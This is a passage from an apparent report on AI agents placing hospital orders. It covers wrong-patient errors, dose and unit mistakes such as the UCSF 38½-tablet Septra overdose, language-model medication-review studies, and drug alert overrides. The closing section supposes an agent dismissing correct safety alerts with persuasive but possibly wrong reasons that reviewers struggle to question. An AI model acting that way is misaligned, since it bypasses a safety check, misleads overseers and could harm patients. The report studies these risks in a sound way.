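| Emergency department | 157.8 | 161.3 | 34.5% |
| Inpatient | 185.6 | 185.1 | 53.7% |
| Outpatient | 7.9 | 8.2 | 83.4% |
| All | 90.7 | 88.0 | 66.2% |

The limit made no detectable difference (odds ratio 1.03, confidence interval 0.90 to 1.20). The researchers cautioned that clinicians who could open four records mostly opened one, which made the two groups more alike. That explanation is weaker for the emergency department, where about two-thirds of the sessions in the four-record group had several records open and the rates were still almost the same. A large benefit there is unlikely, although the interval (0.83 to 1.20) does not rule out a modest one. Interruptions may explain the result, since a doctor who returns from one can write in the wrong record even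 if it is the only one open.

### How an agent can pick the wrong patient

An agent that writes orders through FHIR should make the most common human errors in choosing a patient less often, because it does not click on rows or lose its place when a nurse asks a question. This is an inference from how agents work, and it applies less to an agent that operates the screens, which can still select the wrong row.

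The people who work with the agent still get interrupted. A doctor might walk into the next room with the previous patient's visit open on a tablet. Software that turns speech into orders might then correctly draft the new patient's orders but put them in the previous patient's record.

An agent can also pick up a wrong identifier from its source material. A message may give only a surname that two patients share, or an earlier task may have left another patient's number in the text the model is reading. A document may also be mislabeled, sometimes by AI. *One note in three* (2026), a check of three AI scribes that write notes from recorded visits, verified about 49 distinct errors of invented identity across 34 consultations. One note called the patient "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand nobody had mentioned, and another described a John Smith as a 32-year-old woman. None of the three scribes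 had access to a patient record in this test, so a scribe that gets the name from the EHR should make fewer such errors.

Clinicians were inheriting identity errors before AI agents existed. Green and Adelman discuss a case on AHRQ PSNet in which a clinic checked in a new patient as another man. The new patient's test results went into that man's record, and nobody noticed until he saw them on the patient portal and called the office. A prompt showing the doctor the name on the open record might not have helped, because the record had been wrong since check-in. An agent could spread such an error further because, as *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* points out, a mistake about identity at the start can affect every later action.

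### Agents that don't notice a mismatch

In *Clinical agents fail silently on patient identity* (2026; preprint titled *Clinical Agents Don't Care*), Eyal Klang and colleagues tested whether agents notice when patient identities conflict. They gave agents real emergency department records, ten visits from one patient at a time, and told them to copy the diagnosis codes from each visit's header into the patient's record. The agents could answer "UNKNOWN" or abstain if unsure.

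The researchers then altered one of the ten visits by replacing the whole header with another patient's, changing one digit of the medical record number, or shifting the age. Six models made 1.2 million tool calls in total. GPT-4.1 marked the swapped header as unknown in 17.4% of runs and never detected a changed number or age. GPT-4.1-nano caught 4.4% of the header swaps and under 1% of the other changes. GPT-5-chat never identified a mismatch, although it left out a response in 12.6% of cases. The agents usually copied the codes into the altered charts, and the preprint concludes that the main danger is attaching data to the wrong patient rather than choosing the wrong code.

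The results do not give an error rate for orders, because the agents were copying codes and the researchers planted every mismatch. The models also date from 2025, so current ones may do better, and an explicit instruction to compare identities might also have helped. But one thing made the test easy, which was that nine matching visits surrounded the altered one. A doctor choosing a patient from a list rarely has such a clear comparison.

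Ordinary software can detect a one-digit difference every time, so there is little reason to give that comparison to a language model. Deciding what to compare is harder. Re-entering initials works for a doctor because the doctor has a particular person in mind. An agent asked for the patient's initials, sex and age could copy them from the record it has already opened, and they would match even if that record was the wrong one. A useful check would need a source the agent did not choose, such as the appointment list or the identifier attached to the original message. If that source is wrong too, as in the check-in case, someone has to ask the patient.

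Hospitals could also limit an agent's access to one patient at a time. Scale AI's *Clinicare Bench*, a test environment for clinical agents, provides tools that retrieve one patient's chart. A hospital could restrict write access in the same way and start a fresh session for each patient, which would keep identifiers from earlier tasks out of the text the model reads. *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads* (Klang, Omar and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect support for this. When the number of tasks rose from 5 to 80, a single agent's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 16.6%, while a design with a separate worker for each task fell from 90.6% to 65.3%. The study measured accuracy on retrieval, extraction and dosing, not wrong-patient errors. The 2019 trial is weak evidence against such a limit, because it tested how people, not agents, work with several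 open records.

### Why the count could fall to zero

The retract-and-reorder measure may miss most of an agent's wrong-patient orders, though this is an inference from how the measure works and has not been tested on agents. The measure depends on the prescriber noticing the error and correcting it within minutes, so it would miss any error the agent doesn't notice. Even errors the agent corrects might not be counted, because the query that Spector and colleagues describe excludes orders created by computers.

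A measure that counts only the wrong-patient orders that get taken back could be misleading. Suppose clinicians place 100 wrong-patient orders per 100,000 orders and take back 60 of them within minutes. The measure would show 60, and the other 40 would continue to the pharmacist and nurse. If an agent took back none of its orders, the measure would show zero whether it placed 20 wrong-patient orders or 80. The hospital would see the same apparent improvement in both cases, even though the number continuing to the pharmacist and nurse would halve in the first and double in the second.

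The measure also misses errors caught in draft orders, because a doctor who spots the wrong name rejects the draft before there is an active order to retract. If the doctor notices only after signing, the measure may count the error as the doctor's own.

Hospitals could instead count orders that anyone cancels and re-enters for another patient. Spector and colleagues already suggest looking at orders that a different clinician cancels. In one study that Garrod and colleagues reviewed, pharmacists cancelled nearly half of the medication orders identified as errors. Nurses sometimes catch a wrong-patient order because it doesn't fit the patient's condition, or because a task they expected is missing. Hospitals could count rejected drafts in the same way if the software prompted clinicians for a reason, but both counts would miss errors that nobody notices.

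Software could compare the patient on each order with the patient in the request that started the task, and flag any order for a patient whose record the agent never opened. These checks would miss errors that were already in the request or in a mislabelled document. To estimate those errors, a hospital could plant mismatches in a test system, as Ghafouri (2026) did with 60 wrong-patient faults in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* It could also have people trace a random sample of real orders back to the conversation or message behind them.

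Random samples have to be large. At 58 errors per 100,000 orders, reviewers would find about one error in every 1,700. They would need to review about 5,200 orders in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that an agent's error rate was below that. The comparison would still be uneven, because the 58 includes only errors that clinicians noticed and corrected themselves. For a fair comparison, a hospital should audit a sample of its clinicians' orders in the same way, preferably before the agent starts writing any.

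## Choosing the drug, dose and unit

After opening the right record, the prescriber has to choose a drug, a dose, a unit and a frequency. On an ordering screen, this mostly means picking from lists and editing values the software has already filled in, and prescribers can make errors doing either.

### Slips at the ordering screen

In *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers*, Alshahrani, Marriott and Cox (2020) interviewed 23 doctors, nurses and pharmacists who prescribed at a large hospital in the English West Midlands. Eighteen of them mentioned picking the wrong item from a drop-down list, where the drug next to the intended one may treat an unrelated illness. The software also suggested names after a few typed letters, and touch screens made it easier to hit the wrong one. A junior doctor contrasted this with paper, where "you know what you're writing".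 The interviews record errors that prescribers remembered, so they don't measure how often such errors happen.

Prescribers can also order the wrong dose by accepting a default. One patient in the same hospital took a 10 mg tablet of baclofen, a muscle relaxant, once a day. The patient had trouble swallowing, so the doctors switched to a liquid, and the software filled in its usual dose for the liquid, 5 mg three times a day. The doctors had meant to change only the form, but the daily dose rose by half. Another doctor said that when patients knew they took bisoprolol, a heart drug, but not how much, colleagues accepted the default dose. An agent that fills in unstated details, as Oracle's does, could make the same mistake unless its designers let it leave the dose blank and ask.

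Order sets extend the problem to groups of orders. Houston Methodist's *ED Sepsis Management* (2026), an order set for emergency patients with severe infection, comes with a saline flush and vital-sign checks already ticked. Central venous pressure monitoring is unticked, with a note that it applies to patients with a particular kind of central line. The ticked items carry little risk, but a ticked drug would be ordered the same way. A doctor who signs a set without reading it orders only the ticked items, and so may order something the patient doesn't need or miss something they do.

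Free text can contradict the structured fields beside it. *The Challenges of Electronic Health Records and Diabetes Electronic Prescribing* opens with a doctor who prescribed mealtime insulin, typed "5 units with breakfast and dinner", and left the default frequency at "twice daily". The bottle said "twice daily", so the patient injected herself on waking and at bedtime, and had three episodes of shakiness and sweating. She had also received a faster-acting insulin with a similar name, so the label may not have been the only cause. In a case from the Pew Charitable Trusts, a doctor typed an instruction not to give a child a drug if the blood pressure was too low, but the nurse's screen did not display that field and the nurse gave the drug. An agent should be good at comparing free text with structured fields, so contradictions like the one in the insulin order may become rarer. It would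 not prevent errors like the one in the Pew case unless it knew which staff could see which field.

Unit mix-ups cause some of the largest errors. Pew also describes a clinician who entered a child's weight in pounds into an EHR that used kilograms, which roughly doubled the recorded weight and led to an overdose. *Impact of Electronic Health Record Systems on Prescribing Errors in Pediatric Clinics* found that the software at one of three clinics accepted weights in either unit.

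A missing unit contributed to a death described in CRICO's *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011). A woman's home medication list gave her digoxin dose as "0.0625" with no unit. By the time she reached a rehabilitation facility, the dose was ten times too high. The resident there correctly converted the wrong figure from milligrams to micrograms and ordered 625 micrograms instead of about 62. The pharmacist overrode a warning that the dose exceeded the daily maximum without calling the resident. A nurse then recorded giving the drug as ordered.

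### How 160 mg became 38½ tablets

One of the best-documented unit errors happened in 2013 at the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Robert Wachter, who led hospital medicine there, described it in his 2015 book *The Digital Doctor*. A 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disorder had come in for a colonoscopy and needed his usual evening dose of Septra, an antibiotic. Septra combines two drugs, and doctors state its dose as the amount of one of them, trimethoprim. The correct dose was one double-strength tablet, which contains 160 mg of trimethoprim according to UCSF's dosing guide.

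The resident first ordered 5 mg per kg for a boy who weighed 38.6 kg. That came to 193 mg, which is more than one tablet and less than two, so the pharmacist asked her to change the order to 160 mg. She typed 160, meaning the total dose. But Salber (2015) explains in *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT* that the software defaulted to the last unit used, which was mg per kg.

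| | What the resident meant | What the order said |
|---|---|---|
| Dose entered | 160 mg | 160 mg per kg |
| Total dose | 160 mg | 160 × 38.6 = 6,176 mg |
| Tablets of 160 mg | 160 ÷ 160 = 1 | 6,176 ÷ 160 = 38.6, rounded to 38½ |

The number typed, 160, happened to equal the strength of the tablet, so the order came to one tablet for each kilogram the boy weighed.

Neither the software's alerts nor the pharmacist stopped the order. Clinicians often overrode alerts for dangerous doses, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015). The pharmacist had to approve every medication order on the children's service, according to *The Digital Doctor*'s chapter *The Pharmacist*. The order came back to him with the number he had asked for but the wrong unit, and he approved it. The hospital's investigation later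 found that his small pharmacy was too busy and prone to distraction, according to *The downsides of automating health care* (2015), by a surgeon who blogs as Skeptical Scalpel.

A $7 million packaging robot collected the tablets, sealed them in barcoded wrappers and bound them on half a dozen plastic rings. Pharmacists no longer checked its output. According to a passage quoted on Nicholas Carr's blog Rough Type, the pharmacist told Wachter that the hospital had dropped that step because the machine was so expensive and so accurate.

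The nurse was working on an unfamiliar ward that evening. She thought the dose looked large and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. According to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), she scanned the first tablet instead, and the computer confirmed the number. She wondered whether the boy was in a research program. His mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure, and he swallowed them all. The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016) reports that he later felt anxious, mildly confused and "numb all over". He then had a major seizure and stopped breathing, but he recovered.

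### Why the later checks passed

The robot and the barcode scanner both worked correctly, but they took the dose from the order and could not check whether it was sensible for a boy of 38.6 kg. The dose looked better supported because the two systems agreed, but their agreement was not evidence that it was right. Carr argued that the sealed, barcoded packages made it almost certain that the nurse would set her doubts aside. *The Impact of Digital Hospitals on Patient and Clinician Experience*, a systematic review, also found concern elsewhere that staff put compliance with the system ahead of clinical accuracy.

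A strange quantity gives people a chance to notice an error, but they don't always notice it. Skeptical Scalpel thought that twenty years earlier, a pharmacist counting out 38½ tablets would probably have questioned the order, and that most nurses would have balked. That is plausible, but in a case on PSNet, a nurse gathered a tenfold overdose by hand without catching the error. A doctor had correctly ordered 800 mg of phenytoin, a seizure drug, and the nurse misread it as 8,000 mg. The nurse took 32 vials from three dispensing machines and gave the whole amount, and the patient died within minutes.

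The overdose is a single case, so it can't show how often such errors happen or whether paper was safer. In UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), Wachter said patients were far safer with computers than without them.

Asking the resident to re-enter the order created the opportunity for the error. Under the policy in Nebraska Medicine's *Antimicrobial Dose Rounding*, the software rounds some doses as the doctor enters them, and pharmacists may round others by up to 10%. Pharmacists could not have rounded 193 mg to 160 mg under this policy, because that is a 17% cut, but automatic rounding might have made the second entry unnecessary.

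An agent could repeat the UCSF error. If someone asks it to change the dose to 160 mg, and it copies the old order and replaces only the number, the unit will still be "mg per kg". Its designers could make it enter both the amount and the unit again with every revision. Ordinary software could also calculate the total dose and reject any order above a maximum, whichever unit the prescriber or agent had chosen.

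### How language models go wrong in drug decisions

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on the records of real patients in north-west England. The model had to find problems with each patient's drugs and propose what to do about them. The researchers deliberately included many complicated cases, and an experienced clinician judged the output for 277 patients.

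The model flagged all 206 patients who had a problem and cleared 59 of the 71 who did not. But it identified every issue and proposed a fully correct intervention for only 71 of the 206, about a third. Including the 59 it correctly cleared, it was fully right for 46.9% of all patients. It also did worse with more complicated patients, with its average score falling from 0.83 for those on four or fewer drugs to 0.65 for those on 15 or more.

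The researchers sorted the mistakes into 178 failures in 148 patients.

| Reason for the failure | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 51 | Withhold methotrexate because it interacts with a painkiller, without first asking a specialist |
| Guideline applied without regard to the patient | 49 | Restart four heart drugs that a frail 80-year-old had stopped nine months earlier |
| Misunderstanding of how care works in practice | 30 | Stop a 1.25 mg ramipril tablet as a duplicate, although the patient needed it with a 2.5 mg tablet to make up 3.75 mg |
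| Right goal, unsafe steps | 23 | Stop amitriptyline at once instead of tapering it |
| Wrong facts | 25 | Treat a brand of nitrate, a heart drug, as an opioid |

Errors of context, the first four rows, outnumber factual errors 153 to 25, or about six to one. Normand and colleagues conclude that giving models more medical facts would not prevent most of the failures. But they also describe the 30 misunderstandings of practice as a gap in the model's basic knowledge. If those count as factual errors, the ratio drops to a little over two to one.

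The prompt probably caused some of the overconfidence. It called for specific actions, such as "Stop diltiazem", and allowed a referral only if the model also stated what needed to happen. In 42 patients the model acted before gathering the information it needed. The one failure that the clinician graded as potentially severe was advice to stop verapamil immediately, although the patient needed it to control heart rate. The prompt's example of a correct answer began with "Stop verapamil immediately", for a patient taking both verapamil and a beta-blocker. Clearer instructions would not have fixed everything, because the model kept reporting prescriptions for two strengths of a drug as mistakes even though the prompt explained that doctors often combine strengths to reach a particular dose.

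If staff had followed the advice without review, 48.3% of the failures would have caused no harm, 43.5% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. These figures come from reviews of long-term drugs, where there is often time to correct a mistake, but in an emergency there may be no time. The model dates from August 2025, was given only coded data without free-text notes, and could not look anything up, so a current agent with access to drug references might make fewer errors and a different mix of errors.

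### What the agent never retrieves

A model's reasoning can also be sound when the record it was given is incomplete. Long records may not fit into a single request, so many tools first search the record and give the model only the parts that seem relevant. In the NHS data, half the patients had at least 666 recorded events, and one had more than 31,000. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues, 2026) argues that information missed in this search will become a bigger problem than information the model invents.

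Their main reason is that invented facts are easier to check than missing ones. A tool can link each statement to its source, so a doctor can check whether the source supports it. A missing fact has no link, so the only complete check is to read the whole record, which uses up the time the tool was meant to save. They also expect search to improve more slowly than the models. In an ongoing interview study, all eight clinicians had raised invented facts as a concern, but none had thought seriously about missing information until the interviewer brought it up.

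Suppose the man with pneumonia once had a dangerous fall in platelets after heparin, which is closely related to enoxaparin, and the reaction is recorded only in a scanned letter from another hospital. An agent that never retrieves the letter could order enoxaparin and correctly cite his kidney function and the absence of bleeding. The order could seriously harm him even if every link were correct.

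Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no large study measuring the effect of such omissions, so their claim still rests on argument. The NHS evaluation gives some reason to doubt that retrieval is the main limit. The model in that evaluation received each patient's full coded record, without having to search for it, and still misjudged the context. In some cases this was because the data didn't include the patient's prognosis or goals of care, which better search could not have found. An agent can also use FHIR to request all of a patient's structured entries, such as allergies and active drugs. The danger of omitting something is therefore probably greatest with notes, letters and records from elsewhere.

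### Treatments the model leaves out

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, took 100 real written consultations between doctors and specialists, made 1,000 variants, and had specialists rate 4,249 possible actions. In results updated in 2026, 20 recent models and four clinical tools that search medical sources gave advice with the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Doing nothing would have had that potential in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out a treatment or test that the patient needed.

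*IatroBench* (2026) found that six models scored higher on its harm scale for omissions than for harmful recommendations. Their average scores for omission ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, while none averaged above 0.61 for harmful recommendations. GPT-5.2 had one of the widest gaps, with 1.13 for omission and 0.09 for harmful recommendations.

These results may not apply directly to ordering. Wu and colleagues compared written advice with a long list of appropriate actions, and a brief answer will miss more of them. The general-purpose models did better when asked to be complete. *IatroBench* was designed to study omission specifically and used another AI model for scoring. The balance was different in the NHS evaluation, where the model got only some of the issues right for 85 patients. For 57 of them, its list included at least one wrong issue, and for the other 28 the list was correct but incomplete.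 But the clinician saw the model's list before judging it, which may have made missing items harder to notice.

Omissions are hard to catch in a hospital that relies on people to review orders. If an agent drafts orders for antibiotics and fluids for a patient with sepsis but leaves out blood cultures, the pharmacist has no culture order to question, so the doctor has to remember that one is needed. Doctors can also cause omissions themselves. In a trial with 101 physicians, Wu and colleagues found that those who had AI help often left out appropriate actions that the AI had suggested.

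### Turning conversations into orders

An agent that listens to a visit has to work out which remarks are orders. *Overview of the MEDIQA-OE 2025 Shared Task on Medical Order Extraction* (Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) describes the first research competition on this problem, which drew six teams. *Assessing Large Language Models for Structured Medical Order Extraction* (2025) used general-purpose Llama models to extract each order, its reason and the part of the conversation it came from. The models had trouble with times and numbers, occasionally invented content, and sometimes cited only part of the relevant exchange. Larger models given a few examples did better.

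Times and numbers determine the frequency and the dose, so these weaknesses are worrying. But they are weaknesses of research systems from October 2025, and the products hospitals can buy now may have a different error rate.

Spoken orders already led to errors when people typed them in. For *Understanding the Nature of Medication Errors in an ICU*, Cho, Park and colleagues (2014) watched nurses give drugs in two Korean intensive care units. In 306 administrations under orders with no apparent error, they found 58 mismatches between the order and what the nurse did. Spoken orders accounted for 37 of these, including all three wrong-drug cases, in which staff had confused rapid-acting with regular insulin. The researchers attributed the mismatches with spoken orders to doctors entering them incorrectly afterwards. An agent that drafts the order while the doctor is still speaking would remove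 the delay and let the doctor correct the draft on the spot, unless the agent missed the remark and drafted nothing.

### Which errors a reviewer would notice

The Korean study also measured which ordering errors nurses caught. Of 534 orders, 286 contained at least one error, nearly always missing information such as the route, which the ordering system did not require. Nurses handled about 96% of those omissions correctly by following their units' protocol. They did much worse with the 13 orders that had an unclear dose. Eight of these led to overdoses of furosemide, a drug that makes the body lose water, and the observers saw no nurse check with the doctor. The sample is small, but it suggests that people supply obviously missing information more reliably than they question an order they think they understand.

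Slips made on an ordering screen often look odd because they have nothing to do with the patient's condition. The neighbouring drug in a list may treat a disease the patient doesn't have, and confusing the units can multiply the dose by 39. A pharmacist can notice such errors, and a simple dose limit can flag the excessive dose.

The NHS model's mistakes would be harder to spot. Ramipril at 2.5 mg is an ordinary dose, and guidelines recommend statins for people with heart disease. A dose limit would stop neither order. The agent could also attach a reason that states the guideline correctly but doesn't apply to the patient. To catch that, the reviewer has to know why the 80-year-old stopped taking her drugs.

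The studies measured these errors separately, through interviews with prescribers, observation of nurses' responses, and a clinician's classification of the model's failures. We can therefore only infer that reviewers would miss more of an agent's errors because each comes with a plausible reason. The NHS evaluation provides weak evidence for this. In 95.7% of patients, the clinician agreed with the model on whether there was a problem, but the model's answers varied enough between repeated runs that Normand and colleagues would have expected only 87.8% agreement. They took the gap as a sign that seeing the model's answer had influenced the clinician, whose only task was to look for faults.

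A draft order could show the reviewer whether each value came from the doctor's words, an earlier order or a default. A reviewer who sees that nobody stated the bisoprolol dose knows to question it. To notice treatments the agent never considered, the reviewer would need a separate list of what patients with the same condition usually receive.

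## Safety alerts and why they are overridden

Clinicians override most drug alerts, as the pharmacist did with the dose warning in the digoxin case. Anyone planning to let an agent write orders needs to know why they dismiss so many alerts and whether the agent would receive alerts too.

### How often prescribers override alerts

The most studied alerts warn that two drugs may interact. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies of these alerts and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of them (confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Override rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

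*Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an earlier review of 34 studies by Villa Zapata, Subbian and colleagues, found override rates of 55% to 98%. Adding up the alerts in the 29 studies that reported full counts gives an override rate of about 90%, but three-quarters of those alerts came from one study of ten American sites, where the rate was 91%. The 79.8% estimate is probably lower mostly because it averages across studies, which gives large studies less influence.

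Clinicians override other kinds of alerts at similar rates. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a review of 23 studies that also covered alerts about allergies, doses, duplicate drugs and kidney function, found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%.

### Justified and unjustified overrides

An override can be the right decision. If the man with pneumonia has a recorded penicillin allergy but took amoxicillin last year without trouble, a doctor may have good reason to dismiss the allergy alert. Researchers usually judge overrides by asking a pharmacist or physician to compare the prescriber's reason with the patient's chart and published guidance.

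An outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues, included in the 2020 review, shows that how often clinicians override alerts is a poor measure of the quality of those decisions.

| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% |
| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% |

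Prescribers overrode allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but nearly all of the allergy overrides were right and nearly all of the kidney overrides were wrong. A hospital that looked only at the override rate would have treated the two as the same problem, although it probably needed fewer allergy alerts and more attention to the kidney alerts.

The share of overrides judged appropriate varies widely between studies. For drug interaction alerts, it ranged from 0% to 95% in the 2020 review. The 0% should carry little weight, because Villa Zapata and colleagues list only 15 overridden interaction alerts for that study. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, but each study used its own criteria, so differences in strictness may explain part of the variation. O'Sullivan and colleagues found a similar spread, with 3.2% to more than 90% of overrides judged inappropriate.

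Only five of the 44 studies in the O'Sullivan review assessed clinical outcomes. Villa Zapata and colleagues cite one study in which adverse drug events followed 9.4% of inappropriate overrides and 4.3% of appropriate ones. The difference suggests that reviewers' judgments of which overrides were appropriate track real risk. It doesn't prove that the overrides caused the extra injuries, because patients whose doctors made poor decisions may also have been sicker.

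It is also uncertain how much good the alerts do. In the Australian Pharmacist article *Are pop-ups doing more harm than good?*, Melissa Baysari of the University of Sydney described a five-year study of five Australian hospitals. Some turned on drug-interaction alerts and others did not, and the alerts reduced neither clinically relevant interactions nor harm. Her team had trouble finding hospitals willing to leave the alerts off, because everyone assumed they worked. Five hospitals are a small sample, but the wider literature is too weak to contradict the result. According to the review *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, only 2 of 13 randomized trials concealed which group the next participant would join, and only about a fifth of before-and-after studies allowed for seasonal changes.

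### Why most alerts can be false alarms

An alert can detect most dangerous orders and still be wrong nearly every time it appears. Suppose 100 of 10,000 orders are dangerous, and an alert fires on 80% of the dangerous orders and 10% of the safe ones. Prescribers would see 80 correct alerts and 990 false ones.

- Of the 100 dangerous orders, 80 set off the alert and 20 do not.
- Of the 9,900 safe orders, 990 set off the alert.
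- The alert therefore fires 1,070 times, and 80 ÷ 1,070, or about 7.5%, of those alerts are right.

The alert is still informative, because an order that triggers it has a 7.5% chance of being dangerous, compared with about 1 in 450 for an order that doesn't. But a prescriber who overrides every alert will be right more than nine times out of ten, and will rarely see a bad result when the override is wrong. Dismissing alerts without reading them therefore becomes a natural habit, and it lets 80 dangerous orders through.

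Two prescribers with the same override rate can also have very different results. In the table, prescriber A reads each alert and is good at recognizing false alarms. Prescriber B clicks through nine out of ten alerts without reading them.

| Orders that set off the alert | Number | Overridden by A | Overridden by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 80 | 32 | 73 |
| Safe | 990 | 942 | 901 |
| Total | 1,070 | 974 (91%) | 974 (91%) |

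A and B both override 91% of alerts, the rate in the large American study. B lets through more than twice as many dangerous orders and changes 89 safe orders for no reason, against 48 for A. A hospital has to examine which alerts people override to tell A from B.

When dangerous orders are rare, cutting false alarms helps more than catching the last few errors. In the example, if the alert caught all 100 dangerous orders but still fired on 10% of the safe ones, only about 9% of alerts would be right. If it caught the same 80 but fired on just 2% of the safe orders, 29% would be right. According to O'Sullivan and colleagues, common ways to cut false alarms are to show only the more severe interactions and to take the patient's laboratory results into account. For example, an interaction that raises potassium matters more if the patient's potassium is already high.

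### Alert fatigue is hard to measure

Researchers often explain overrides by alert fatigue, the idea that people who see too many irrelevant alerts start to ignore the relevant ones too. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one gave a working definition of alert fatigue, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Most reviews reported how many alerts appeared or how often clinicians accepted or overrode them, but only three reported how many overrides were inappropriate.

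The lack of a definition matters because different causes need different remedies. Ray and colleagues argue that if fatigue were the cause, people should override all types of alert at similar rates. If people mainly misjudge one type, such as drug interaction alerts, the problem may be how those alerts explain the danger, and showing fewer of them could do harm by removing true warnings. In Nanji's study, the override rate for duplicate drug alerts was less than half the rate for interaction alerts, which suggests that people weren't overriding alerts indiscriminately.

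Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a significant, sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. This would distinguish clinicians who have grown tired of alerts from those who never found them useful. In a study of hospital doctors, Newton et al. (2026) recommend also asking clinicians about their experience, which alert counts can't capture.

### A trial of alerts that were hard to dismiss

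One response to overrides is to make alerts harder to override. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested this in a trial published in 2010. They chose the combination of warfarin, which slows clotting, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic in the UCSF overdose, because patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Strom called the pair "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter", according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system.

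The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to two groups. In the first, a "nearly hard stop" blocked the second drug unless the clinician certified, through a deliberately inconvenient process, that the patient needed both. In the control group, a pharmacist intervened, as was usual practice. The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes of the alert.

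| | Nearly hard stop | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 194 | 148 |
| Desired responses | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Patients whose treatment the intervention delayed | 4 | – |

The block changed what clinicians did far more than usual practice did, and the difference was much too large to be chance. But the university's ethics board stopped the trial early, in February 2007, six months after it began in August 2006, because four patients in the first group had to wait for a drug they needed immediately. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. Penn Medicine says none of the four came to harm.

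At the control group's rate, clinicians would have given the desired response to about 26 of the 194 alerts, so the block produced roughly 85 more, with one known delay for every 21 of them. Whether the extra responses justified the delays depends on how many of the 85 patients would otherwise have bled, which can't be determined from the researchers' main measure. The researchers counted it as a success when a clinician reordered the drug after 11 minutes, and also when a clinician wrongly gave up on a drug the patient needed.

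The board had at first refused to approve the trial because the block seemed so certain to work that withholding it from the control group would be unethical. Its reversal is a good reason to test even safeguards that look obviously beneficial. The two hospitals later decided to have a pharmacist call whenever someone ordered both drugs. About 300 patients a year still received the combination, sometimes for good reason, as with some patients who had HIV.

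### Whether alerts fire on an agent's orders

Hospitals mostly built their alerts for people working at a screen, so an order sent through FHIR may not set them off.

The usual way to connect outside decision support to an EHR is CDS Hooks, a standard from HL7, which also publishes FHIR. A hook is a set moment in a clinician's work when the EHR contacts a checking service. The most relevant hook, defined in HL7's *Order Sign*, fires when a clinician is ready to sign an order. Suppose the resident is about to sign an order for enoxaparin. The EHR sends the service the resident's and patient's identifiers and the full draft order, including dose and route. If the service finds that the patient already takes another anticoagulant, it can return a warning before the order becomes active.

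This arrangement suits an agent that drafts orders, because the doctor's signature still triggers the check and the doctor sees the result. But when an agent places a direct order, the entry is already active and no clinician reaches the point of signing it. HL7 also expects the hook's user to be a practitioner, and its *Da Vinci* guide, which uses hooks to find out what an insurer will cover, ties them to "user workflow". A vendor could run the same checks on every order that arrives through FHIR, but the hook's definition doesn't guarantee it. Letting an agent order without a signature could therefore also remove the alert unintentionally.

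Oracle's interface shows why a hospital can't assume that the standard works as it does in the textbook example. According to Oracle's *Create a medication request*, a new medication request must have the status "active", so an agent using this call can't submit a draft. The request must also be labeled as a reported record rather than the original source, which sounds more like noting a drug the patient says he takes than prescribing one. The documentation doesn't specify whether such an entry triggers the usual alerts.

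A developer with a related problem asked Oracle Cerner staff in a forum thread, *Posting in medicationRequest* (Appelbaum, 2022), how an app that calculates doses could show the doctor its result before signing, so that nobody had to retype it. A staff member replied that a request written through FHIR would appear on the Orders tab, but wasn't sure it could join the signing process, and suggested CDS Hooks, which the company was still developing. The product may well work differently now, four years later. HL7 also received a proposal, *Add write guidance to MedicationRequest*, to support writing unsigned medication orders. It closed the request without action and suggested a broader discussion of writing to records.

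A hospital can check which alerts appear in its own system by sending a set of known dangerous orders through the agent's route in a test environment. It would have to repeat the test after updates, since alerts can stop working without anyone noticing. If some alerts are missing, the software around the agent could send each proposed order directly to the checking service and continue only after it gets a response.

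### What an agent might do with an alert

An agent that does receive an alert can read the thousandth warning as fully as the first, and look up the patient's potassium or previous prescriptions in seconds. It might show no fatigue on the measure Ray and colleagues propose. But that measure looks for decline, so it would miss an agent that handled kidney alerts badly from its first day. An agent may also become less reliable during a long session, since a single agent's accuracy fell sharply with more tasks in the workload study by Klang, Omar and colleagues.

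An agent could dismiss correct alerts and give persuasive reasons for doing so. Prescribers who override an alert most often choose a stock phrase such as "will monitor", which gives a reviewer little information. An agent could instead write a paragraph about the patient's stable kidney function and the short course of treatment. That paragraph might be correct, or it might rely on an outdated laboratory result. A reviewer would find it harder to question than a stock phrase and might stop checking sooner.

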